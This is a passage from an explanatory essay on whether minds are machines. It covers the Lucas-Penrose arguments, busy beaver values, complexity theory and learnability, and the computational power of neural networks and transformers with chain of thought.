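|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the mathematician can prove | Consistent (proved by Reinhardt) |
| The mathematician can prove that some machine does so | Consistent (proved by Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine of which she can prove that it does so | Contradictory (proved by Reinhardt) |

The last two claims differ in the same way as knowing that some lottery ticket will win and knowing which one will. Koellner suspects that confusing them has led people to think they had refuted mechanism. Since the first claim is consistent with EAT, no argument that uses only EAT's assumptions can refute it. Consistency doesn't show that the claim is true, and a critic of mechanism may still look for further assumptions, but EAT already contains every assumption that Lucas made explicit.

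The contradictory claim is also about mathematical proof, not knowledge in general. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, noted that a person could have very good inductive evidence that they are a certain machine, which a neuroscientist might get by examining their brain. The person could then infer that the machine's Gödel sentence is probably true, but this would not be a mathematical proof, and the machine could draw the same inference from the same evidence.

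### Penrose's new argument

Penrose presented two arguments in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). One concludes that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it yields only truths. This conclusion agrees with Benacerraf's. Penrose went on to argue that we could know any algorithm we use to be sound, because we could inspect its axioms and rules one at a time and would not rely on rules we found doubtful. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that the algorithm might simulate an entire brain. We could rewrite it as axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain, and then nobody could see whether they were valid.

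The other argument doesn't require anyone to inspect F. It goes roughly as follows, based on the short version in Penrose (1996):

1. Suppose that F captures everything I can prove, or in short, that I am F.
2. I prove only truths, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On our supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and F′ doesn't prove it.
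5. I have now proved that if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. Since F captures everything I can prove, F proves this conditional.
6. F′ contains F and the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F.

This argument is much cleverer than Lucas's because it derives F's soundness from the supposition that I am F. Its weakness is the assumption in step 2 that I can prove my own soundness.

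Chalmers, following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, showed that a contradiction follows even from the weaker assumption that I am certain of my own consistency. Let D be a sentence that is true exactly when I do not believe D. If I believed D, I would also believe that I believed it, and so believe that D is false. My beliefs would then be inconsistent. Since I am certain that they are consistent, I conclude that I do not believe D. But then D is true, so now I do believe D, and my beliefs are inconsistent.

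This reasoning doesn't require me to be a machine. If a mind with no program would run into the same contradiction, then the contradiction gives Penrose no reason to reject the supposition that I am F. Instead, Chalmers drops the assumption that we can be certain of our own consistency.

Penrose answered that the contradiction arises only when beliefs are unrestricted. He considered only statements that a given program never stops. A mind could be right about all such statements, and trust itself on them, without paradox, because D is not one of them. But the restriction also affects his own argument, because the conditional that F has to prove in step 5 contains the clause "I am F", which isn't a statement about whether a program stops. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, finds that a related restriction, to statements of arithmetic, blocks the step, but that with no restriction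 Penrose's two principles about provability contradict each other.

Logicians have since looked for a theory of truth in which the argument works. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, formulated a theory called DTK, in which Gödel's disjunction is provable, Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend the two steps that Koellner rejects, but they don't reach Penrose's conclusion. On their reading, a formal system would miss at least one truth outside arithmetic that people know, but it might still prove every truth of arithmetic that people can know.

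### Gödel's developing mind

Gödel also made an objection that doesn't use his theorems, in a 1972 note headed "A philosophical error in Turing's work" (printed in his *Collected Works Volume II*, 1989). Turing had assumed that a clerk has finitely many states of mind. Gödel replied that the mind is "constantly developing". We come to understand abstract terms more precisely as we use them, and new ones keep appearing. The number of distinguishable states may be finite at each stage, but over time it may "converge toward infinity".

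Gödel's example was set theory, where mathematicians have kept finding stronger axioms about the existence of infinite sets. Each can settle questions that the earlier axioms left open. If this development followed a systematic method that no machine could carry out, people could use the method to calculate an uncomputable function. He conceded that nobody had such a method and that finding one would require a "substantial advance" in our understanding of the basic concepts of mathematics.

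An unlimited number of states would not be enough to let a clerk compute what no machine can. Suppose that the clerk uses a table with one state on Monday, two on Tuesday and so on, and that a recursive function gives each day's table. A universal machine can do the same work with a fixed, finite number of states, by calculating each new table and writing it on the tape. The growth could lead beyond Turing machines only if the sequence of tables were uncomputable. In his introduction to the note, Judson Webb similarly argues that a universal machine makes up for its lack of complicated states by keeping complicated descriptions on its tape. We also do not need a separate state of mind for each number we can think of, since we can work with long numbers digit by digit.

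Webb thinks the objection has more force if it is about the meanings of abstract terms, because a mathematician might grasp something in them that no written description can replace. Gödel seems to have had something like this in mind. According to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel agreed that Turing's argument holds if the brain works basically like a digital computer and there is no mind separate from matter. He accepted the first condition but called the second "a prejudice of our time". His disagreement with Turing was therefore largely about whether the mind is physical, which mathematical logic can't settle.

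### The busy beaver function

In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues connected Gödel's remark about convergence to infinity with the busy beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó had introduced in 1962. Its value BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape and uses only blanks and strokes.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
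|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB(n) | 1 | 6 | 21 | 107 | 47,176,870 |

BB(5) is 47,176,870, so a five-state machine that is still running after that many steps on an initially blank tape will never halt. If a program computed BB, we could use the same test for machines with any number of states. Any program and its input can be built into the table of a machine that starts on a blank tape, so this would solve the halting problem. Since no program can solve the halting problem, no program computes BB.

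Bringsjord's argument, which uses a version of the function that counts strokes left on the tape, is roughly this:

1. People have found the first few values.
2. If people can find the value for n, they can eventually find the value for n + 1.
3. Therefore people can find the value for every n.
4. No Turing machine can do this, so people can do something that no Turing machine can.

The second premise gained some support in 2024, when an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no halting five-state machine runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that runs for exactly that long in 1989. The collaboration reduced the 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion, five-state tables to about 181 million cases to check, and wrote programs to recognise various ways of running forever. A few machines needed individual proofs. The proof assistant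 Coq then checked the whole proof.

Six states are far harder. In 2025 the same community showed that BB(6) is larger than A(5, 2), an entry in the next row of the Ackermann-Péter table. That entry is a tower of twos, minus 3, in which the height of the tower is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Finding BB(6) exactly also requires settling every six-state machine that might run forever. One of these, called Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and keeps adding half of the current number, rounding down:

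8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, …

The machine halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Seven of these ten numbers are even and three are odd, and the even numbers' lead seems likely to grow, but when the machine was discovered in 2024, nobody could prove that it never halts.

The five known values don't show that people compute the function, since for any finite list of values, some program outputs it. Bringsjord's conclusion requires the second premise to hold for every n, and success in the first few cases is weak evidence that it does. No single effective method can take people from each value to the next, because a machine could follow the method too and would then compute BB. People would need new ideas without end. Turing considered a similar case in 1936 and did not count it as computing a sequence.

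The new ideas would eventually have to include new axioms. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a machine with 745 states that halts exactly if ZFC, the usual system of axioms for set theory, is inconsistent. If ZFC proved that BB(745) = k for some number k, it could also prove that Riebel's machine is still running after k steps, and hence that it never halts. ZFC would then have proved its own consistency, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. So anyone who wants to establish the value of BB(745) needs a principle that goes beyond ZFC and a reason to believe it. Perhaps people can always find such principles, but this is close to Gödel's belief that no mathematical truth is forever beyond us. In his argument, Bringsjord assumes a special case of that belief without giving a reason to accept it.

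### Infinite-time machines and AI

In *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications*, Weerawarana and Braun (2025) apply hypercomputation to the theory of AI. An infinite-time Turing machine, like the accelerating machine, can finish infinitely many steps, and it can then continue computing from the result. It can solve the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines. Weerawarana and Braun use such machines to describe deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They also propose a new design, which they present as a practical way to realise the idea and a route to human-level cognition.

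Describing a system with a more powerful model does not give the system more power. Adding 2 and 3 can be described as the work of a machine that has an oracle for the halting problem but never uses it. An ordinary computer running a neural network does finitely many calculations on numbers with finitely many digits before it produces an answer, and a clerk could do the same. The proposed design may be efficient or easy to interpret, but if it runs on ordinary computers, it computes nothing that a Turing machine can't. Showing that minds or AI systems are hypercomputers would take evidence that they actually complete infinitely many steps or do something equivalent.

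### What AI proofs change

People have also long predicted that machines will never do anything original. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". Gödel concluded in a manuscript of the 1930s that machines could not replace mathematicians, because no mechanical procedure can solve certain problems about equations. The mathematical results that AI systems obtained in 2026, especially the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, are strong evidence against such claims as forecasts about mathematical research. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so the proof cannot be explained as a machine repeating what people had already worked out.

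These results don't change the logical question. Lucas had already granted that machines might outdo people at nearly everything, so a machine that proves a hard theorem does not refute him. Such a proof shows neither that the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence nor that people can't. It also adds nothing to what we know about which theorems machines can prove in principle, since a search through all possible proofs eventually finds every theorem without any originality. But an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10²⁰⁰ texts of only 100 characters, which is too many to search, so the AI systems must have found their proofs far more efficiently.

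## Time, memory and the problem of finding the program

A function counts as computable if some program works out its values, even if each value takes longer than the age of the universe. The clerk in Turing's analysis never runs out of time or paper, so the definition sets no limit on how much time or memory the program uses.

The table of all of a person's answers shows how much this leaves out. Suppose that every input is 100 words long and that the vocabulary has 10,000 words. The table then needs

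10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even at one entry per atom the table would fill 10³²⁰ universes. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help enough. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ inputs would remain.

A short program can sometimes replace such a table. A table of the sums of all pairs of 50-digit numbers would also have about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, but the method taught in school finds any of these sums in 50 column additions. Whether we can build a machine that answers like a person therefore depends on whether some program for doing so is small and fast enough to run, and whether anyone can find it.

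### Polynomial time

Complexity theory studies what computations cost. It counts a program's steps and compares them with n, the length of the input. A program runs in polynomial time if there are fixed numbers c and k such that it stops within c × nᵏ steps on every input of length n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. At a billion steps per second, the difference between polynomial and exponential time looks like this:

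| Length of input | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 second | about 3 × 10²⁸⁴ years |

The length of a number is how many digits it has, and a method that looks easy can be slow relative to the length of its input. Ladha and colleagues give the example of the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The input 1,000,000 has seven digits, but the millionth Fibonacci number has 208,988. Each extra digit in the input makes the answer about ten times as long, so just writing it down takes exponential time.

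Truth tables take exponential time too. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a formula is true in at least one row, but a yes answer is easy to check given the right row. The class NP contains the problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a machine can check in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is an open question, though most complexity theorists expect that it doesn't. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

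NP-hardness describes a problem as a whole, and many individual cases of an NP-hard problem are easy. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while codes remain unbroken.

The Cobham-Edmonds thesis is the claim that the feasible problems are exactly those in P. It is named after Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, who both suggested in 1965 that polynomial time was a good way to make feasibility precise. One reason to accept it is that a polynomial-time program can run another at each of its steps and still take polynomial time overall, as long as the inputs stay polynomially long.

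Experience also supports it. Edmonds studied how to put as many people as possible into compatible pairs, with nobody in two pairs. For 100 people and 1,000 compatible pairs, trying every set of pairs means about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. Edmonds's method takes on the order of 10 million steps, and later methods take on the order of 10,000. Ladha and colleagues argue that this is typical. In their view, the breakthrough is finding any polynomial-time method, and faster ones follow.

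This definition of "feasible" still matches ordinary usage only loosely. A program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible, although at the speed in the table it would run for 40 trillion years on an input of length 2. The definition also excludes a program that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps, which is only about 22,000 steps for an input of length 100,000.

### Turing's clerk on a budget

Turing's analysis of the clerk supports the Church-Turing thesis. Ladha and colleagues looked for a similar argument for the Cobham-Edmonds thesis by repeating the analysis with a clerk who has only a feasible amount of time and paper.

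Most of the analysis of a human clerk stays the same when time and memory are limited. The alphabet, the number of squares the clerk can see at once and the number of states of mind are already finite and don't grow with the input, so only the tape and the number of steps need new limits. A limit on steps also limits the tape, because the machine needs at least one step to reach each new square. The analysis therefore leads to a Turing machine that must stop within some feasible number of steps, f(n), where n is the length of the input, but it doesn't imply that f is a polynomial.

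Turing didn't have this difficulty, because the line between finite and infinite is sharp, unlike the line between feasible and infeasible. The philosopher Michael Dummett pointed out that if n is feasible, n + 1 seems to be feasible too, and repeating this step makes every number feasible. Adapting Gandy's argument about machines doesn't help either. A Turing machine needs about f(n)² steps to simulate a device with f(n) parts for f(n) steps, so the argument has to assume that the square of a feasible limit is feasible.

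Ladha and colleagues go further and argue that no analysis of this kind could single out P without solving famous open problems. Suppose the clerk may toss a coin and occasionally make a mistake. The matching class is BPP, the class of problems that a machine with random bits can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Nobody knows whether BPP is larger than P. In their view, an analysis precise enough to single out P would have to show whether the coin helps, which would settle this question.

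That seems too strong. An analysis could show that P describes what is feasible for a clerk without a coin and BPP what is feasible for a clerk with one, without settling whether the two classes are equal. But it would also leave open which clerk "feasible" refers to. The Cobham-Edmonds thesis is a useful convention with good evidence, but its support is much weaker than that of the Church-Turing thesis.

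### Efficient simulation and quantum computers

Different machines can need different amounts of time for the same task. To check whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape has to move back and forth between the two ends, which takes about n² steps. A machine with two tapes can copy the word onto the second tape and compare the two in about n steps. The gap between such machines is never much larger than this, because a one-tape machine can simulate T steps of a machine with several tapes in about T² steps.

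The extended Church-Turing thesis generalises this to the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every reasonable model of computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. The original thesis ignores time, so it doesn't imply the extended one. "Reasonable" usually means that someone could build the machine, which makes the extended thesis partly a claim about physics.

Quantum computers are the main challenge to the extended Church-Turing thesis. Shor's factoring method runs in polynomial time on a quantum computer, which no known method does on an ordinary one, and the best known general simulations of quantum computers on ordinary computers take exponential time. If large quantum computers are possible and ordinary computers can't factor in polynomial time, the extended thesis is false. Some computer scientists, including Leonid Levin and Gil Kalai, doubt that anyone can build large quantum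 computers that work. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't simulate quantum computers in polynomial time. Such a proof would also settle a long-standing open problem by showing that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory can't be solved in polynomial time.

The physical argument about the brain requires only that some Turing machine can simulate a brain, so none of this affects its conclusion. But an exponential slowdown would, in practice, prevent anyone from running the simulation.

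### Must human thinking be tractable?

People answer questions within seconds, using brains of limited size. In 2008 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij defended the tractable cognition thesis, which says that minds compute only functions that can be computed with realistic resources. The usual formal version requires these functions to be computable in polynomial time.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use this requirement to test psychological theories. These theories often describe an ability as a function without specifying how the brain computes it, and the function may be intractable. One example would be a theory that people running errands always take the shortest round trip through all the shops. For 20 shops there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ round trips from home, and the general problem is NP-hard. A better theory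 would be that people find a fairly short trip, or that they find the shortest one only when there are few shops.

The second revision also shows a limit of the exact version. An exponential-time method can be quick on small inputs, and people may never face large ones, so a mind does not strictly need polynomial-time methods.

The thesis, if true, is encouraging for people who want to build machines. If minds compute tractable functions, and ordinary computers can do the same computations with a polynomial slowdown, then some program gives human answers without a table of 10⁴⁰⁰ entries or exponential time. The thesis also makes it hard to argue that people surpass machines by solving intractable problems.

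### Learning a function from its values

A program can exist without anyone knowing how to find it. Nobody can write out the rules people follow in conversation, so engineers use machine learning to search for a suitable program from examples.

In the 1960s E. Mark Gold studied an idealised version of this. A learner sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2), … of a total recursive function one at a time, and after each value it guesses an index for f. The learner identifies f if, from some point on, it keeps making the same correct guess. There is no time limit on each guess, and the learner needn't be able to detect when it has reached that point.

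Some large classes are learnable in this sense. A clerk can list all the primitive recursive functions, so the learner can always guess the first function on the list that fits the values so far. Every wrong function before the right one eventually disagrees with some value, and the learner discards it. The method fails for the total recursive functions because no clerk can list them all without including partial ones, and checking whether a partial function fits may never finish.

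Gold proved that every other method fails too: no computable learner identifies all total recursive functions. Given any learner, the following procedure produces a function that it doesn't identify:

1. Start with the single value 0.
2. Continue the values so far with 0s only and, separately, with 1s only, a little further each time, until the learner changes its guess on one of the two continuations.
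3. Keep the values that led to the change and return to step 2.

Step 2 has to end if the learner identifies every total recursive function. Continuing with 0s forever and continuing with 1s forever give two different recursive functions, so the learner must settle on different guesses for them and change its present guess on at least one. But if step 2 always ends, the procedure goes on forever and produces a total function that a clerk can calculate. The learner changes its guess about this function infinitely often, so it doesn't identify the function.

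For example, a learner might always guess that the latest value will repeat forever. After 0, it predicts more 0s, so the procedure adds a 1. It then predicts more 1s, so the procedure adds a 0. The result is 0, 1, 0, 1, …, a pattern that a child would recognise but this learner never does. A better learner would get this function right but fail on a more complicated one.

Gold's theorem applies equally to people if their learning is computable. It doesn't show that human behaviour is unlearnable, since a learner can succeed on a smaller class, such as the primitive recursive functions. These include every function computable in polynomial time, because the time limit replaces the unbounded search. If the exact version of the tractable cognition thesis is true, the simple learner with the list would eventually find a program for the functions that a mind computes, but this might take a very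 long time. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, texts of 1,000 binary digits, and a program for human conversation is presumably much longer.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that learning to behave like a human is intractable for every method. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects examples of situations and of what people did in them. Each situation is a string of n binary digits. The engineer has several advantages over real ones:

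- the examples contain no errors and come from the true distribution of human behaviour;
- she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet;
- a program that behaves in the right way exists and fits within her limit on size;
- the program she finds only has to do slightly better than chance.

"Slightly" means that the margin over chance stays above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, so it may shrink as n grows. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, then with n = 100 and d = 2 the program has to be right only 50.01% of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts.

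The proof starts from another problem, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. The task is to look at random pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and decide whether a small, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

A fast learning method would solve Hirahara's problem. We could treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh pairs. If any program did clearly better than a coin flip, a perfect program would exist; if none did, a perfect program almost certainly wouldn't exist. Since the problem is NP-hard, no such method exists unless NP problems have fast randomised solutions. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that arguments of this kind rely on widely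 believed but unproved assumptions, such as that P differs from NP and that BPP doesn't contain NP.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately.

This conclusion doesn't follow. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the pairs in the proof may come from any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, and it is highly structured. Human chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. The theorem shows that no fast method learns every distribution the proof allows, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

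Guerzhoy points out that if the proof worked for human behaviour, it would work just as well for telling bright images from dark ones, because it uses no facts about people. Yet that task is easy to learn.

Dr. Ingenia's generous conditions don't solve this problem. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a harder task than Dr. Ingenia does, and that the theorem therefore gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. But Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on every permitted distribution, while a real engineer's has to work on only one. Language models already predict the next word of human text far better than chance, as we would expect if this distribution is learnable.

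A defender of the theorem could argue that people, like Turing's clerk, can follow any program with pencil and paper, including one that encrypts messages, and that nobody can learn to predict the output of a good cipher from examples. Guerzhoy replies that the result depends on what the examples contain. If they leave out a secret key, the task is impossible, but we learn little about human thinking from that. If they include the intermediate steps or the text of the program, learning may be easy. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

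In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that speak. If producing such creatures is an intractable problem, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. But another possibility is that the general problem is intractable while the case that arose in evolution was easy, which is the same distinction that undermines the theorem.

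### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P differs from NP, that only rules out polynomial-time methods. Complexity theorists needed stronger assumptions to say how slow the best method must be. *ETH and SETH lower bounds* (Pilipczuk, 2017) gives the example of finding a tour that visits every point of a network exactly once. The fastest known method took about 1.657ⁿ steps for n points. The assumption that P differs from NP seems too weak to show whether a faster method could take only, say, 2^√n steps.

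The Exponential Time Hypothesis filled this gap. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from n letters can be true. The formula is a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", each with at most three parts. The hypothesis is that every method needs at least 2^(sn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed s greater than 0. A strong version is that, with longer conditions, no method does much better than checking all 2ⁿ rows of the truth table.

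AI systems refuted both in October 2026. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation that its AI found, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proof that the Lean proof assistant checked, and simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The new methods are subexponential, so their running time eventually falls below 2^(sn) for every fixed s greater than 0. They are not polynomial, so they don't show that P = NP.

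Results that assumed either hypothesis have lost their support. Chia, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Complexity for Quantum Problems from Size-Preserving Circuit-to-Hamiltonian Constructions*, used the strong version to show that an ordinary computer can't do much better than 2ⁿ steps on a problem about the energy of n quantum bits. This limit may still hold, but it now needs another argument. Results that assume only that P differs from NP are unaffected, as is the uncomputability of the halting function, which never depended on any such assumption.

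The theorem about Dr. Ingenia is also unaffected, because it relies on NP-hardness and on the assumption that BPP doesn't contain NP. But van Rooij and colleagues wrote that attempts to scale up must use "astronomical" resources, and these assumptions don't imply that. For example, a running time of n^(log log n), with logarithms to base 2, eventually exceeds every polynomial but stays below n⁵ until n reaches about 4 billion.

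## What neural networks and AI agents can compute

When engineers use machine learning to find a program, they are usually looking for the parameters of a neural network. What a network can compute depends on how precisely it stores numbers, how much memory it has and how many steps it may take. In the summer of 1951, Kleene worked out what networks with limited precision and memory can compute.

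### What a finite net can recognise

McCulloch and Pitts had left it unclear what their nets could do without a tape. Kleene (1951) found their account of nets with feedback "obscure" and started again in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a memorandum published as a paper in 1956. He asked which events a net can recognise. An event is any property of the signals that have reached the net so far, and the net recognises it if a certain neuron fires exactly when the event has just occurred.

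Suppose that one signal arrives at each tick, either 1 or 0. Kleene's regular events start from events that concern a fixed number of recent ticks, and three operations build the rest:

- either of two events occurs;
- one event occurs and another follows it immediately;
- an event repeats any number of times, including none.

One regular event is that the number of 1s so far is odd. In modern notation, where \* means zero or more repetitions, it is written 0\*1(0 or 10\*1)\*. This means any number of 0s, then a 1, then any number of blocks that each add either no 1s or two. A device with two states, even and odd, can recognise this event by starting in even and changing state at every 1. If the signals are 1, 0, 1, 1, its states after each signal are odd, odd, even, odd.

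A finite automaton is a device with finitely many states in which the present state and the incoming signal determine the next state. Kleene proved that nets of McCulloch-Pitts neurons can recognise every regular event and that no finite automaton can recognise anything else. These nets can therefore do whatever any other finite digital device can.

Kleene also described an event that no such device can recognise, in which 1s have arrived at the square-numbered ticks (1, 4, 9, 16, …) and at no others. After the 1 at tick 10,000, for example, a device with 100 states should receive 200 zeros and then a 1 at tick 10,201. But during the run of zeros, it must return to an earlier state within 100 ticks, and it then repeats the same cycle of states until a 1 arrives. If a 0 arrives by mistake at tick 10,201, the device enters a state it was already in earlier in the run, when the input was still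 correct, so it can't detect the mistake. A primitive recursive function can easily check the same signals.

### Every real computer is a finite device

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has 128 billion bits, so its memory can be in 2^128,000,000,000 states, a finite number with about 39 billion digits. Strictly speaking, the laptop is therefore a finite automaton and cannot compare two rows of strokes of arbitrary length. Even its halting problem is solvable in principle, because a program that runs without further input for more steps than the laptop has states must have repeated a state and will never stop. Rabin and Scott, whose 1959 paper helped found the theory of finite automata, thought that finiteness gave "a better approximation to the idea of a physical machine" than Turing's unlimited tape.

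A brain is also limited to what a finite automaton can compute if noise leaves it with only finitely many states with reliably different effects, but a person with a pencil and a growing pile of paper is not. Kleene suggested thinking of a Turing machine in this way, as a finite automaton that can also store information in its surroundings and retrieve it later.

It is still useful to ask what a device could do if it lasted forever. Kleene pointed out that explaining behaviour over a fixed finite time is trivial, as the table of a person's answers also shows. His example was Solomon Grundy, who burns his hand on a stove on Monday. If Grundy's nerve nets could respond only to events of fixed length, he would need one net to keep his hand off the stove on Tuesday, a partly different one on Wednesday, and so on. A theory that covers an endless life has to describe a compact mechanism that works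 on any day.

The definition of "Turing-complete" uses the same idealisation. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate any Turing machine, given enough memory and time. The laptop qualifies because its owner can add memory without rewriting the programs.

### A tape inside a number

A network can also have unlimited memory without growing, if each neuron can store a number exactly. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that such networks can simulate every Turing machine. At each step, a neuron adds up the other neurons' values, each multiplied by a weight that is a fraction. It keeps the sum if it lies between 0 and 1, replaces anything lower with 0, and replaces anything higher with 1.

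The construction treats the tape as two stacks of symbols, one on each side of the head, with the nearest symbol on top. A neuron stores a stack as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. For example, the stack 1, 0, 1 is

q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

The network can work on this number with simple arithmetic:

- To read the top symbol, it computes 4q − 2, which is 1.4375 here. A neuron cuts this down to 1, so the top symbol is 1.
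- To remove that symbol, it computes 4q − 3 = 7/16, which is the code of the stack 0, 1.
- To put a 0 on top of the original stack, it computes q/4 + 1/4 = 119/256, which is the code of 0, 1, 0, 1.

The network runs only a constant factor slower than the machine it simulates, and 1,058 neurons are enough to simulate a universal machine. But each additional symbol takes up two more binary places, so an ordinary computer's 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have 53 significant binary digits, can hold only about 26 symbols. If the neurons can output only 0 or 1, the network is a finite automaton again.

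Siegelmann and Sontag also showed that networks whose weights can be any real numbers can compute non-recursive functions. The digits of a single real weight can encode the answer to every halting question, so the network only has to look the answers up. But someone would have to know the answers to set the weight, and no physical device could hold it exactly.

### Transformers that write down their steps

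Most language models are now transformers, networks that take a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and produce one more token. The text passes through a fixed number of layers, which combine information from different positions by taking weighted averages, an operation called attention. The transformer then adds the new token to the text and runs again. The tokens a model produces before its answer are called its chain of thought.

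Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much these extra tokens add for an input of length n:

| Number of written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | It cannot simulate every finite automaton |
| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at best: it still cannot tell in general whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two places |
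| Proportional to n | It can recognise every regular event |
| Polynomial in n | It can solve exactly the problems in P |

The limits in the first two rows depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. These limits arise because a transformer handles all positions at once in a fixed number of layers, whereas an automaton may have to go through n states one after another. Writing intermediate results lets the transformer go through the states in order too.

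With enough steps, the transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the symbol written, the move and the new state. To get the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves to locate the head's square and finds the latest token that records a write there. If there is none, the square still has its original symbol. When the transformer imitates the addition machine on 2 + 3, its first two tokens record moves to the right, so the head is on the third square. No token records a write there, so the square is still blank, and the third token is "write 1, move right, halt".

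Jorge Pérez and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete, but their proof assumed unlimited precision and a design with separate parts for reading and writing. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof applies to a slightly modified version of the design that language models use. It needs precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to count positions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reduces this growth to the logarithm of a logarithm. For a run of 10¹⁸ steps, the double logarithm to base 2 is about 6.

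### One fixed model

These proofs still assume that the model can look back over everything it has read and written, however long. Real models have a context window, a limit on how much text they can take in at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give 256,000 tokens as an example. If there are 100,000 different tokens, such a window has about 10^1,280,000 possible contents, so a model that sees nothing else is a finite automaton.

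Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that many "Turing-complete" results are about a family of models, in which longer inputs get a model with a larger context window or higher precision. Turing-completeness requires one system that works for inputs of every length. This is a fair criticism of how people describe the results, though the proofs still help work out how much memory and precision a task needs.

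Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, come closer to a single model. They keep the number of parameters and the precision fixed, and change only the length of the context window and the formula that tells the model how far apart two tokens are. They proved that a transformer with a window of length s can do the same computations as a Turing machine with a tape of length s, up to a constant factor in the length, as long as the input fits. Since the simulated machine can be universal, one set of parameters is enough for every computable function, provided the prompt contains the right program.

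Li and Wang add that the model could work without a program in the prompt by simulating Leonid Levin's universal search, which tries all programs in parallel. For problems whose solutions are easy to check, this search is slower than the best program by at most a constant factor. But the constant is enormous, since it doubles with each binary digit of the best program.

Without a growing window, everything depends on what happens to the text that no longer fits. Cui and colleagues compare several methods.

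Many coding assistants replace old text with a summary when the window fills up. If the summary has a maximum length, the system has a fixed amount of memory, and by Kleene's theorem it can recognise only regular events. It cannot check in general whether two texts are identical, because no short summary can preserve every detail of a long text. (Actual coding assistants can also save files, which changes the result.)

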